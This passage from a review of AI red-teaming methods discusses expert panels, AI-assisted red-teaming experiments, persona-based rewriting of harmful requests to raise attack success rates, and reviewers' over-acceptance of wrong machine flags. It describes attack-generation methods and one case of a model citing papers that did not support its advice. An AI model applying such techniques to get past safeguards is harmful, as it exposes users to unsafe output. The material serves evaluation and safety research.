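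Teams often drop the cases that experts dispute. For *SafeMed-R1*, at least two clinicians reviewed each item that the model had failed five times, and the team removed or rewrote items on which the experts couldn't agree. This is reasonable for training data, because a model can't learn much from contradictory examples. But in a test of expertise, dropping disputed cases removes the difficult ones and makes the experts look more reliable than they are at work.

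It would be better to keep the disputed cases and report them separately. Panel members can write down their verdicts and reasons before they discuss the case. If one doctor changes her mind when another shows her a new guideline, she was missing a fact. If they still disagree after reading the same guideline, the question is probably a matter of judgment, and the developer will have to choose a policy. A layperson who disagrees with half of a divided panel hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

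### Regional and lived knowledge

Some organizations recruit testers for their knowledge of a place or language. In July 2026, Microsoft announced its External Red Team Alliance in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026). It has funded 18 university labs on six continents and is building a network of specialists who can join its tests, including people who know particular languages and cultures. Microsoft's reason is that no internal team could have all the knowledge required.

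That is very likely true, but the announcement includes no test results and no comparison of regional specialists with Microsoft's own staff. Microsoft can't require the university labs to make that comparison because its gifts to them are unrestricted, but it could include one in its work with the specialists.

Language and local knowledge are hard to separate because they usually come together. Suppose the online shop opens in Brazil. It could compare Brazilians who live there, people who left Brazil as children but still speak Portuguese, and foreigners who use machine translation. If the emigrants do as well as the residents, the shop mainly needs Portuguese speakers and can recruit them anywhere. If the residents find more, current knowledge of the country probably matters too. An exercise with only native speakers, like the bias challenge in Singapore, can't show what other people would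 have missed.

The same tests work for lived experience, which is also a kind of knowledge. In a study by Kim and colleagues, South Korean participants tested chatbots for a stereotype about their own universities. A follow-up study could give graduates of Seoul universities the same task and have a judge compare the findings without knowing which group produced them.

A planted-fault test could mix replies that subtly express a stereotype about certain universities with replies that discuss the same universities fairly. People who have experienced the stereotype may catch more of the stereotyped replies. They may also flag more of the fair replies, or fewer, because they know how the stereotype is usually expressed. Comparing their hit rates and false-alarm rates with those of other participants would show whether their experience helps them tell the two kinds of reply apart.

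The hard part is deciding which replies are demeaning. If only people from the targeted group can judge this, they would be both taking the test and marking it. To avoid this, the organizers can recruit one set of people from the group as a panel of judges and another as testers. The test then measures how well someone predicts what members of the group find demeaning, which is probably what a developer wants to know. Panel members will disagree on some replies, since people with the same background don't all take offense at the same things.

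The answer also matters for the testers' welfare. Several of Kim and colleagues' participants found the task distressing. If outsiders can do some of the testing equally well after reading a good briefing, the people the stereotype hurts most won't have to do all of it.

### When the model knows more than its tester

Expert judgment becomes a weaker standard as models improve. Pan and colleagues cite work by Brodeur and others in which a language model outperformed physicians on a range of written reasoning tasks. Draelos and colleagues called an answer acceptable if it was as good as one a board-certified physician would write. A physician using that standard might mark a better answer as wrong, for example because it follows a guideline she hasn't read yet.

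Agreement scores can also be lower for a judge that is more accurate than the panel. Suppose the panel is right about 90% of yes-or-no questions, a model is right about 95%, and their mistakes are unrelated. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which is 86% of the time (0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05). A less accurate model that made exactly the same mistakes as the panel would score 100%. When a model and a panel disagree, somebody has to look at the cases to decide which is wrong.

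Planted errors are less of a problem here, because whoever planted them knows where they are, however much the model knows. Organizers can also choose questions whose answers don't depend on anyone's opinion. For example, a later biopsy may have settled a diagnosis, and running a piece of code shows whether it crashes.

Testers can also catch mistakes by a model that knows more than they do, if they have time to look things up. Chang and colleagues' student reviewers had access to a medical library but still found many errors subtle and slow to verify. In one case, ChatGPT cited three real journal papers, none of which supported its advice. A doctor relying on memory might have accepted them, while a layperson with library access and patience could have found at least some of the problem. The same people could therefore get quite different results with twenty minutes per answer than with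 one.

Testers also need a way to flag answers they can't judge. Ganguli and colleagues suggested letting crowdworkers mark attacks that take expertise to evaluate. Experts should have the same option, so organizers can send those answers to another specialist or check them against the evidence.

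## Experiments that give human red-teamers an AI assistant

A red-teamer can also work with an AI assistant that suggests attacks, points out possible failures and drafts the report. Mulla and colleagues recommended combining people and programs, but they couldn't tell from their logs whether the combination helps. Researchers can find out by having the same people test the same target with and without the assistant.

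Early work of this kind was small. In *Exploring Empty Spaces* (2024), 18 experienced red-teamers at Apple tried a tool that helps people add new examples to a set of test sentences. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment, in which 71 students tested a shopping assistant much like the one in the online shop example.

### How the work was divided

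The students' testing tool had three AI helpers, and a fourth combined their reports afterwards. Each helper, which the paper calls an agent, is Gemini 2.5 Flash with its own instructions. To test whether the shopping assistant will recommend an unsafe car seat, for example, a tester enters the product, the kind of shopper she is pretending to be and the type of failure she is looking for. The first helper, the Scenario Generator, proposes three messages, each with an attack strategy and a reason for trying it. She can send one, edit it, ask for others or write her own.

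When the red-teamer ends the conversation, the Detector analyzes it and flags any failure, along with its type, location and risk level. After she confirms or dismisses the finding, the Report Generator drafts a report of three or four sentences, which she can edit before submitting. The Synthesizer later groups everyone's reports by attack strategy, failure type and product category so that the developer's staff can look for patterns.

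Park and colleagues sort the work into three categories. In automated work, a program does the job without a person reviewing each output. In augmented work, a person decides whether to accept what a program proposes. In reserved work, a person does the job without AI help.

| Activity | Category | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing attacks | Augmented | Scenario Generator proposes, tester chooses |
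| Reading replies and deciding what to try next | Reserved | Tester |
| Identifying failures | Augmented | Detector flags, tester confirms or dismisses |
| Writing the report | Augmented | Report Generator drafts, tester edits |
| Combining reports | Automated | Synthesizer |
| Deciding which failures matter | Reserved | Developer's staff |

The researchers based this division on earlier studies and on 15 meetings with three practitioners over four months. It follows the view, shared by Zhang and colleagues, that automation should complement human judgment. But the experiment compared having all three helpers with having none, so it can't show whether each activity is in the right category.

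### The rise in successful attacks

The participants were students in one course at a US university, and most had never done any red teaming. In February 2026, each spent 12 minutes testing with the helpers and 12 minutes without, trying to find as many failures as possible. Participants' attack success rates averaged 4.0% without the helpers and 14.2% with them.

The results are similar when all attempts are counted together. Participants succeeded in 11 of 248 attempts without help and 51 of 310 with it. Nine of the 71 participants succeeded at least once without help, and 32 did with it. Thirty had a higher success rate with help, six had a lower one, and the other 35 did not succeed in either round.

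The individual results imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 15 percentage points for the average gain, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Its size is much less certain because most participants made only a few attempts per round, and a single success in three attempts gives a rate of 33%.

Thirty-five participants worked without help first and 36 worked with it first. This balances out the effect of ordinary practice, which helps whichever round comes second, but not the effect of learning from the suggestions. Someone who had just seen a dozen suggested attacks could reuse the ideas in the unassisted round, which would make the helpers look less useful than they were. Park and colleagues don't report the two orders separately. Comparing only the first rounds would avoid the problem, but with half the data.

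A more serious problem is that participants judged their own attacks. A language model extracted each verdict from their notes and reports, with instructions not to form its own opinion. Participants could see the Detector's assessment and a drafted report before they submitted a verdict, but only in the assisted round. The success rate could therefore have risen because the attacks were better or because participants called more of the replies failures, as Park and colleagues acknowledge.

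The attacks that participants wrote themselves are a useful clue:

| Attack | Successes | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-written, no help available | 11 of 248 | 4.4% | 2.5% to 7.8% |
| Self-written, help available | 17 of 132 | 12.9% | 8.2% to 19.7% |
| Written by the Scenario Generator | 34 of 178 | 19.1% | 14.0% to 25.5% |

The difference between the last two rows could easily be chance (*p* = 0.165). The difference between the first two is harder to attribute to chance (*p* = 0.004), but both calculations treat several attempts by one person as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are. Attacks that participants wrote themselves apparently succeeded about three times as often when the helpers were available, even though the Scenario Generator hadn't written them.

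Participants may have learned from the suggestions they saw. The Detector may also have persuaded them that more of their attacks had worked. Or the people who chose to write their own attacks may have been better at it. The 558 attempts are few enough for judges who don't know which round each came from to reread them all, which could distinguish the second explanation from the other two. Park and colleagues recommend that future studies do this.

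### Breadth of exploration

With help, participants tried an average of 3.3 attack strategies instead of 2.5, and 3.1 product categories instead of 2.5. The average number of distinct combinations of strategy, product category and failure type rose from 3.2 to 4.1. The small increase in failure types, from 2.4 to 2.6, could be due to chance.

Much of this extra breadth probably came from participants making more attempts. They averaged 4.4 with help and 3.5 without, an increase of 25%, while the number of distinct combinations rose by 28%. In both rounds, nearly every attempt was a new combination. Helping people work faster is useful, but it's a different benefit from giving them a wider range of ideas.

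As a group, the students had already tried every strategy and targeted every failure type without help, but the helpers led more of them to use the rarer strategies. The median strategy had 10 users without help and 21.5 with it, and four strategies that three or fewer people had tried without help each had at least four users with it. This might benefit a company with only five testers a lot, since it can't count on one of them thinking of an unusual approach, but it would probably benefit a contest with hundreds of entrants less.

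The measure also favors the Scenario Generator, because the researchers counted strategies from the same list they had given it. They would have labeled a new kind of attack as the nearest strategy on the list or as "Other", which mostly covered messages too vague to count as an attack. The study therefore can't show whether the suggestions made people more or less likely to invent new kinds of attack.

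### Suggestions as a starting point and a template

Participants could ignore the suggested attacks. Of the 71 participants, 21 never used them, 33 used only them, and 17 mixed them with their own. In a survey afterwards, 24 participants said the suggestions had led them to consider attacks they might not have imagined, while 10 said their own attacks were more creative or effective. The suggestions seem to have helped most when people didn't know where to begin. One participant said they couldn't think creatively enough in the time available.

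Six participants described anchoring, or staying close to the first suggestion they saw. One said that after using a few suggestions, "I started to write my own prompts that followed a similar style." Another wondered whether seeing examples early had limited their thinking. Six may be an undercount, because participants weren't asked about anchoring directly and people don't always notice when they are imitating something.

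Imitation can also help a beginner learn. A participant who found it easier to write attacks after seeing some examples was probably copying them to some extent, and may have become a better attacker as a result. But if 71 people all learn from the same model, their attacks may become more alike even as each person improves, so that each extra person adds less. To measure this, researchers would have to compare the wording and ideas of different participants' attacks in the two rounds, which Park and colleagues leave to future work.

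### Flags and drafts that people rarely changed

The Detector flagged a failure in 275 of the 310 assisted attempts (88.7%). Participants entered the same failure category as the Detector for 264 of the 275 (96%) and the same severity for 222 (81%). They submitted 150 of 160 drafted reports (94%) without edits and changed the other ten. The median report was 52 words with help and 16 without, but most of the extra words came from the Report Generator. One participant felt less connected to the assisted reports and "didn't spend much time actually thinking about it".

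The category figure is hard to reconcile with the success rate, so these rates may not be strong evidence that people accepted whatever the helpers gave them. Participants agreed with the Detector's category on 264 attempts, yet only 51 attempts counted as successes. Either they often entered a category for attacks they thought had failed, or the model that extracted their verdicts made many mistakes. The severity ratings have the same problem. Without help, participants rated 35 attempts High or Critical, although only 11 had succeeded.

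Park and colleagues don't explain the mismatch. Participants may have used these labels to describe an attack's goal, whether or not it worked. If so, the 96% overstates how often they accepted the Detector's finding that something had gone wrong.

It's also unclear how often the Detector was right. At least 224 of its 275 flags were false alarms if the participants' verdicts were correct, but if the flags were correct, participants missed most of the failures. Either is believable, since one participant complained that the Detector "wanted to over report" and another said it had several times caught safety failures they would have missed. The target may have failed often, because its instructions told it to put customer satisfaction first and give a clear recommendation in three to five sentences.

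Because the study did not use planted faults, its data can't distinguish participants who agreed with a correct flag from those who agreed with a false one.

Time pressure could also explain the low editing rate. Participants had 12 minutes to find as many failures as they could, and editing reports left less time for attacking. Many of the drafts may also have been good enough without edits. A tester whose employer checked the reports would have more reason to edit them.

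A false flag from the Detector could still do more damage in this system than a bad attack suggestion, which usually just fails. The Report Generator based its draft on the Detector's explanation, and its instructions were to name the type of failure, with no guidance on what to write if there had been none. A false flag could therefore become a well-written report of a fault that didn't exist. The helpers and the target also ran on the same family of models, so the Detector could miss a false product claim for the same reason that the target made it.

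Park and colleagues distinguish between help that gives people material to think about, such as suggested attacks, and help that does some of the thinking for them, such as a finished assessment. The distinction is sensible, and participants wrote 43% of the attacks themselves but very few of the reports. But the experiment didn't vary the kind of help, so this difference could also come from the time limit or from people enjoying inventing attacks more than writing them up.

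### What practitioners needed before they could act

For their second study, Park and colleagues interviewed four practitioners who evaluate AI systems or manage their risks, all of whom worked at or with the same e-commerce platform. Each tried the testing tool, read two or three of the students' records and explored a dashboard of the combined results. By then, the researchers had extended the tool to multi-turn conversations, which the 71 students had not tested.

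All four began by asking how often attacks succeeded, where they succeeded and how bad the results were. The dashboard included failed attacks, so they could compare the number of failures with the number of attempts. One wanted the first screen to show the success rate for each category, so she wouldn't have to open rows of individual results.

After that, they had different priorities. One started with the most common failure and asked whether the model was at fault or the product lacked a filter. Another would escalate any privacy, fairness or policy failure, however rare. The third wanted to know who had done the testing and what the broad label "safety" covered. The fourth put severity ahead of frequency. A single ranked list of findings would have suited at most one or two of them.

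Practitioners also wanted to repeat the tests. One asked whether she could replay a successful attack under the same conditions after a fix, to see whether the fix had worked. This requires the full conversation and its context, which a short report leaves out. She would also need several runs both before and after the fix, since replies vary.

The AI helpers also needed checking. Practitioners asked when the researchers had last updated the attack strategies, whether these reflected current methods and whether the suggestions were becoming repetitive. One said her team's job was now "to manage the red teaming agents". If fewer attacks succeed in the next round of tests, it may be because the target improved, someone changed the Detector or the suggested attacks went out of date.

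Park and colleagues recommend recording which version of each model was used, which parts of a finding a program wrote, and what the tester changed. With such a record, the practitioners in their own experiment would have seen that almost all the assisted reports were unedited machine drafts. Four people from one platform can't represent the industry, but many developers would probably share these practical requests.

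### Personas as a form of assistance

In *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite harmful requests as a particular person might put them. The model worked from a persona, which is a description of that person with details such as their job, background and motives. The researchers tested the method first as a program working alone and then as a tool for people.

The program built on RainbowPlus, an automated attack tool that rewrites requests using fixed lists of risks and attack styles. The researchers started with up to 150 harmful requests and attacked six models from the GPT, Gemini and Qwen families. GPT-4o rewrote the requests and also judged whether the replies were unsafe. In some versions, the researchers supplied one persona for the whole run. In others, a model generated new personas to suit each request and kept those it rated at least as suitable as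 the current one.

| Method | Average success rate | Diversity score |
|---|---|---|
| RainbowPlus alone | 15.3% | 0.592 |
| With generated red-teamer personas | 22.3% | 0.632 |
| With generated ordinary-user personas | 16.0% | 0.670 |
| With the most successful fixed persona | 25.7% | 0.580 |

Generated red-teamer personas improved both the success rate and the diversity of attacks. The best fixed persona succeeded more often, but its attacks were slightly less varied, as expected when they all use the same persona. Ordinary-user personas mostly added variety. The diversity score measures how little the attacks overlap in wording, so it can rise when a program rewords one idea many times. The success rates depend on a single judge, GPT-4o, which was also one of the six targets.

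Eleven industry practitioners who evaluate or red-team generative AI then tried the method themselves. They all spent about 10 minutes rewriting requests by hand, then 10 minutes using the fixed lists of risks and styles, and finally 30 minutes writing personas and editing the attacks that the tool produced from them. Deng and colleagues don't report a success rate for each session, and the rates would have been hard to compare because the persona session came last and lasted three times as long as each of the others. The study therefore doesn't show that people found more failures with the tool.

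Participants who made more edits to the generated attacks had more successes (a correlation of 0.79), while those who wrote more personas had fewer (−0.68). The researchers suggest that refining an attack is more productive than inventing another persona. They may be right, but participants had to divide half an hour between the two activities, so both correlations may partly reflect the same choice about how to spend that time. People may also have kept editing because their attacks were beginning to work. With 11 participants, the 95% confidence interval for the first correlation runs from 0.35 to 0.94. The paper also cites one participant who wrote many personas and had no successes, but elsewhere describes the same person getting past the model's safeguards.

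The interviews show more about how experienced people use suggestions. All 11 interviewees edited attacks in response to the tool's ideas, and they often kept the general idea but supplied their own context. Some found the suggestions most useful for breaking out of a repetitive pattern, even when they didn't intend to follow them. This is nearly the opposite of the anchoring that some students in Park and colleagues' study described. Experience may explain the difference, because professionals have other ideas to compare a suggestion with. But the tools and tasks also differed, and no experiment has compared how beginners and professionals use the same suggestions.

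Ten of the 11 participants wrote at least one persona based on themselves. Participants were more willing to pursue harmful material through a fictional character than when writing as themselves. One said that writing "I" had felt too close. Fictional personas might therefore reduce some of the distress of red teaming, though the study didn't measure distress.

The personas were a poor substitute for lived experience. One participant observed that most of the generated attacks sounded like an outsider describing a group rather than a member of it. Deng and colleagues agree that generated personas can be stereotypical, and recommend that people from the relevant community review them when the stakes are high.

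### More ideas, fewer recorded findings

*Vipera* (2025) reports a less encouraging result from a controlled study. Twenty students and four experienced auditors looked for faults in Stable Diffusion XL, a text-to-image model. They wrote prompts, chose criteria such as the gender of the people shown, and had a language model label the images by those criteria. One version of the auditing tool gave no further help, and the others added AI suggestions, a diagram of the images' contents, or both.

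Participants used each of three versions of the tool for 15 minutes. They rated their own performance higher with the full version than with the basic one. They also tried more prompts and criteria when they had AI suggestions, but they bookmarked fewer charts and images as evidence, averaging 1.2 per prompt without the suggestions and 0.9 or 0.8 with them.

The order of the versions may explain part of the decline. Everyone used the basic version first and the full one last, and could test the same prompts again, so the easy findings were gone by the third round. Bookmarks are also an imperfect count of findings. Still, trying suggested ideas may leave people less time to look at the results. One experienced auditor said that if he had started with the AI versions, he would probably have relied on their guidance and missed what he learned by examining the images.

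Participants accepted much of the AI's work in this study too. The AI wrote 78% to 87% of the criteria they used and 51% to 62% of the prompts. Many noticed that the model had labeled images wrongly, but only about half tried to correct the labels, and many relied on wrong ones. Unlike in Park and colleagues' experiment, at least some of the acceptance was clearly unjustified. However, the study doesn't report what share of the wrong labels people accepted, which is needed to compare tools.

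### The missing comparison

None of these experiments compared people alone, an AI assistant alone, and both together on the same targets. Park and colleagues tested people with and without AI assistants but did not test the assistants alone. Deng and colleagues tested an assistant alone, but their later study of people using it did not include a comparable success rate.

In Park and colleagues' experiment, a program working alone might well have outperformed the assisted students. The Scenario Generator proposed three attacks at a time, and the average student made about four attempts in 12 minutes. A program could have sent every suggestion immediately and made hundreds of attempts in that time. The students may have helped by choosing realistic products, picking the better suggestions or dismissing false alarms, but the experiment didn't measure any of this.

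Researchers could run the Scenario Generator twice, first with the products and failure types the students chose and then with its own selections. Comparing the results would show how much the students' choices contributed. Neither run would need more students, but someone other than the Detector would have to judge the replies.

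## Why reviewers accept wrong machine output

Most students in Park and colleagues' experiment submitted the AI-drafted reports unchanged. That was a sensible way to save time if the drafts were right, but accepting wrong output causes harm. The figure to measure is therefore the over-acceptance rate, the share of wrong machine suggestions that a reviewer accepts.

### One hundred flags

Suppose a model reads conversations with the online shop's assistant and flags 100 replies as failures. It is right about 70 of them. A reviewer accepts 68 of the 70 correct flags and 24 of the 30 wrong ones.

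The reviewer accepted 92 of the 100 flags, an acceptance rate of 92%. She accepted 24 of the 30 incorrect flags, so her over-acceptance rate is 80%. Her review raised precision, the share of flags that are correct, from 70% to about 74% (68 of the 92 she accepted). After paying for 100 reviews, the shop still has 24 false reports on its list.

The reviewer rejected 20% of the wrong flags and 3% of the correct ones, so she could tell them apart to some extent, but she rarely rejected anything.

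The acceptance rate reveals none of this. Three reviewers could all accept 92 flags out of 100 and do very different work:

| Reviewer | Correct flags accepted | Wrong flags accepted | Over-acceptance rate | Precision afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect reviewer with a better model | 92 of 92 | 0 of 8 | 0% | 100% |
| The reviewer above | 68 of 70 | 24 of 30 | 80% | 74% |
| Reviewer who rejects only correct flags | 62 of 70 | 30 of 30 | 100% | 67% |

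If the shop knew that 70 of the model's 100 flags were correct, it could infer that a reviewer who accepted 92 had accepted at least 22 wrong ones. But the shop would normally estimate the model's accuracy from the reviewers' verdicts, which are what it is trying to check.

Planting wrong suggestions solves this problem. The shop takes replies that careful checking has shown to be harmless, attaches a believable flag to each, and mixes these flags with the real ones. The planted error is in the advice about the answer, not in the target's answer itself as it is in a test of expertise. If the reviewer accepts 16 of 20 planted flags, her estimated over-acceptance rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of 58% to 92%. With 100 planted flags and the same rate, the interval narrows to 71% to 87%. As with planted faults, the shop also has to count the opposite mistake, which here is rejecting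 a correct flag.

Planted flags should resemble the model's real mistakes, which may be concentrated in one kind of case. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports an experiment in which a fictitious AI advised people on 60 tissue samples. It was wrong about all ten samples of one type and right about the other 50. Errors grouped this way can test whether reviewers notice that a model keeps failing on one kind of case, which randomly scattered errors can't do.

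Reviewers would have made some of their wrong acceptances without the machine. If people who saw the same 30 harmless replies without flags would have called nine of them failures, the flags account for about 15 of the reviewer's 24 mistakes. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) makes this kind of comparison for software that helps people review court cases. It measures over-reliance by counting the cases in which people with the software followed a wrong recommendation and people without it got the answer right. Users caught most of the software's mistakes and gained more from its correct recommendations than they lost from the wrong ones, so high over-acceptance is not inevitable.

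Comparing assisted people with unassisted people can also change how a result is interpreted. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. Seeing the model's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. The researchers call this overreliance, but people did no worse with the wrong suggestions than with none, so those suggestions seem to have been useless rather than harmful.

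### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to trust machine output and neglect evidence against it. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes a standard definition that covers two kinds of error: commission errors, in which someone follows wrong advice, and omission errors, in which someone overlooks a problem because the machine didn't point it out. The reviewer's 24 wrong acceptances were commission errors. If the model also failed to flag a reply that disclosed a customer's address, and she never looked at that reply, her over-acceptance rate would not include this omission error.

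Reviewers can make these errors even when they know enough to avoid them. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) describes a test in which 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses reviewed ten historical intensive-care cases. They rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10 without AI, with an AI prediction of emergency risk, with AI notes on the patient's vital signs, or with both.

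Participants distinguished emergencies from other cases 53% to 67% better than without AI when the predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. A drop of 100% would mean that participants could no longer tell the two apart, and a larger drop would mean that they worried more about the other cases than the emergencies. The notes alone had a similar but weaker effect, and adding them to the predictions made little difference.

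The researchers used historical cases, so they knew which patients had needed emergency care. They could also compare judgments with and without AI. The algorithm did poorly on some cases that nurses handled easily without it, yet nurses got those cases wrong when they saw its misleading predictions, so lack of knowledge can't explain the errors. However, the published percentages come from the best and worst predictions, so they don't describe the tool's average effect. Nearly all the participants were students, and the researchers were promoting their own testing method.

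Experience seems to help without removing the problem. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
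|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The differences between the columns overstate the harm of wrong suggestions because they also include the benefit of correct ones. Rates also vary a lot between tasks. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in about a quarter of cases.

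### Anchoring and the search for support

Seeing a suggestion before forming her own judgment can also influence a reviewer. If a failure is flagged as "High" severity, she may lower it to "Medium", even though she would have chosen "Low" without the flag. When she checks the flag, she may look mainly for evidence that supports it.

In *Confirmation Bias*, presented at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave reviewers plenty of time to check a model's answers. They hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to judge GPT-4's answers to 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation of Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and the model chose correctly 75% of the time. Participants knew only that it was usually but not always right.

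For each question, participants first estimated which answer was right. They then saw the model's answer, revised their estimate, spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI, and gave a final estimate. Half also received research questions that the model had written to help them check its answer. The research questions made no clear difference, and participants were right 73% of the time with them and 74% without. They would have been right 75% of the time by accepting every model answer without research.

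Participants moved less toward the model's answer when it was wrong, so they had some ability to detect its mistakes. But their average confidence in the wrong answer still rose after their research. One participant had found nothing "which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". A layperson who reads about surgery for 20 minutes may easily miss a contradiction, so failing to find one is weak evidence. For the 12 questions the model got wrong, experts also thought only 39% of the research questions it suggested were likely to lead a non-expert toward the right answer.

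Recchia and colleagues randomly assigned participants to the two groups and preregistered their main hypotheses. They reworded source material so that nobody could find an answer by searching for the question, and they balanced the order of the right and wrong choices. But every participant saw the model's answer before doing the research. A group that did the research first would have shown how much of the added confidence came from seeing the answer early and how much from the difficulty of the questions. Some of the added confidence was reasonable, since someone who knows little about a subject has reason to place some trust in an adviser who is right three times in four.

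People can also stay close to their own first answer. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, combined ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and detecting fake videos. When the AI disagreed with an answer people had already given, they kept their answer 80% of the time if it was correct, but switched to the AI's answer only 34% of the time if the AI was correct. Answering first seems to protect people from bad advice partly by making them ignore advice in general.

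### The effort of correcting

Accepting a suggestion usually takes one click, while rejecting it may require an explanation. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested whether this extra work changes what people accept. They asked 2,784 crowdworkers in the United States to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from ten tables in companies' greenhouse gas reports. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves and had expert answers for comparison, so they knew which suggestions were wrong.

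The researchers varied three things at random. Half the participants had to type the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggested one, while the others only had to reject it. Half saw three correct suggestions first, and the others saw three wrong ones. Half could earn a £0.75 bonus on top of their £1.95 basic pay if they were among the most accurate 10%. The results cover the last seven tables, where everyone saw four wrong suggestions and three correct ones.

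Having to type corrections led participants to reject fewer suggestions and accept more of the wrong ones. The published version of *Bias in the Loop* (*Harvard Data Science Review*) presents this as one of its two main findings. But these participants also rejected fewer correct suggestions, and their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for those who didn't have to type anything. That gap disappeared when the researchers adjusted for other differences between participants.

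Whether that matters depends on how much harm each mistake does. Accepting a few more false reports does little damage if the shop can easily dismiss them later. But when the model is judging whether replies are safe, the same reluctance could leave a dangerous reply in the finished product.

Attitude to AI, which 1,230 of the participants had described in a survey a week earlier, was the best predictor of performance, ahead of demographic factors such as age or sex. Skeptical participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct ones. The researchers couldn't assign attitudes at random, so skeptics may have done better for some other reason, such as being more careful.

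The experiment also favored skeptics because more than half of the suggestions were wrong. In an invented example, a skeptic rejects 70% of wrong suggestions and 30% of correct ones, while a more trusting reviewer rejects 55% and 15%. On Beck and colleagues' seven tables, the skeptic would be right 70% of the time and the trusting reviewer 68%. If only one suggestion in ten were wrong, the skeptic would still be right 70% of the time, but the trusting reviewer would be right 82%. A company that hired skeptics because of this experiment might get less accurate reviews, although it would still miss fewer of the model's mistakes.

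The bonus had no meaningful effect. It was small and most people could not win it, so a larger one might work, but participants may already have been doing their best. Seeing three wrong suggestions at the start made no meaningful difference either, so it wasn't enough to put people on their guard.

The time participants spent on a verdict was a poor indicator of whether it was right. They took an average of 55 seconds on a correct suggestion and 54 on a wrong one, and they spent just as long on wrong verdicts as on right ones. A manager who looked only for hurried approvals would probably miss many of the mistaken ones.

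### Fluent text as a sign of accuracy

Language models can write a confident explanation for a wrong flag as easily as for a correct one, and a reviewer may take good writing as a sign that the model is right. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this concern plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

In one experiment in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 argued for one of two answers to a question about an unfamiliar scientific or technical development. The researchers assigned it the correct answer in half the sessions and the wrong one in the other half. Human judges were right about 51% of the time before the argument and 49% afterwards. Overall accuracy can't show whether the judges ignored the model or followed it, because judges who believed every argument would also have been right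 about half the time.

Researchers could test the effect of style directly by attaching the same wrong flag to the same reply in three forms: a bare label, a clumsy explanation and a polished one. If reviewers accepted the polished version most often, style would be the likely cause. Comparing only the label with the polished explanation wouldn't be enough, because an explanation also gives reviewers reasons to consider.

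### Lack of the knowledge needed to object

A reviewer who can't judge a flag herself has little choice but to trust it or reject it on a guess. Beck and colleagues' participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or emissions category. When spotting an error required understanding the rules for what counted, they caught only 31%, even though the rules were on every screen.

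They also rejected good suggestions that they didn't understand. One figure was correct, but seeing why required knowing two ways of counting emissions from electricity, and only 21% of participants judged it correctly. A red-teamer who knows little about medicine might likewise dismiss a correct warning about dangerous advice because the advice sounds sensible.

People who lack the knowledge to check a model can still appear to work well with it. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues in which people who consulted a language model did better on difficult questions than the model alone or people without it. On the factual questions, participants who answered correctly had exchanged about 4.5 messages with the model on average, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. Harder questions probably led to longer conversations, which could explain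 some of the difference. But the pattern also fits participants answering the questions they knew and deferring to the model on the rest.

Suppose a reviewer knows 30% of the answers for certain and the model is right 75% of the time on every kind of question. If she defers to the model on the other 70%, she gets 82.5% right (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.75). The pair does better than the model alone, but she accepts every mistake the model makes on those questions. As models improve, a larger share of their remaining mistakes will probably be ones she can't recognize, so a good team score may be a poor measure of her value as a check.

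### Review by several people

The shop could ask three people to review each flag and go with the majority. With reviewers like the one in the example, this would make the results worse. Each has an 80% chance of accepting a wrong flag, so the chance that at least two of the three accept it is 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or about 90%. Majority voting reinforces whatever most reviewers tend to do, including their mistakes. Requiring all three to accept a flag works better:

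| Rule | Correct flags accepted, of 70 | Wrong flags accepted, of 30 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 68 | 24 | 74% |
| Majority of three | about 70 | about 27 | 72% |
| All three must accept | about 64 | about 15 | 81% |

The unanimous rule still lets through half the wrong flags and loses about six correct ones. As with pooled attacks, the real gain would be smaller than calculated, because reviewers tend to be fooled by the same flags. Two reviewers may agree only because both accepted the same suggestion, and Beck and colleagues warn that agreement between people who saw the same machine output can overstate the quality of that output.

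Reviewers also make some of the same mistakes as one another when they work without AI. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis, combined people's separate answers into simulated committees. Without AI, individuals were right 67.8% of the time and majority votes 70.5%. If their errors had been unrelated, the votes would have been right 75.6% of the time, so shared errors removed about two-thirds of the possible gain. AI help during the task lowered the score for shared errors from 47.1 to 25.7. So AI doesn't always lead people to make the same mistakes, though here it may have helped mainly by preventing mistakes that many of them would otherwise have made.

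In discussion, a skeptical reviewer can persuade the others, but the majority may persuade her instead. *Check the box!*, a paper on AI in hiring, describes a flight simulation in which crews were as subject to automation bias as people working alone. A second crew member adds little protection if both rely on the same faulty instrument.

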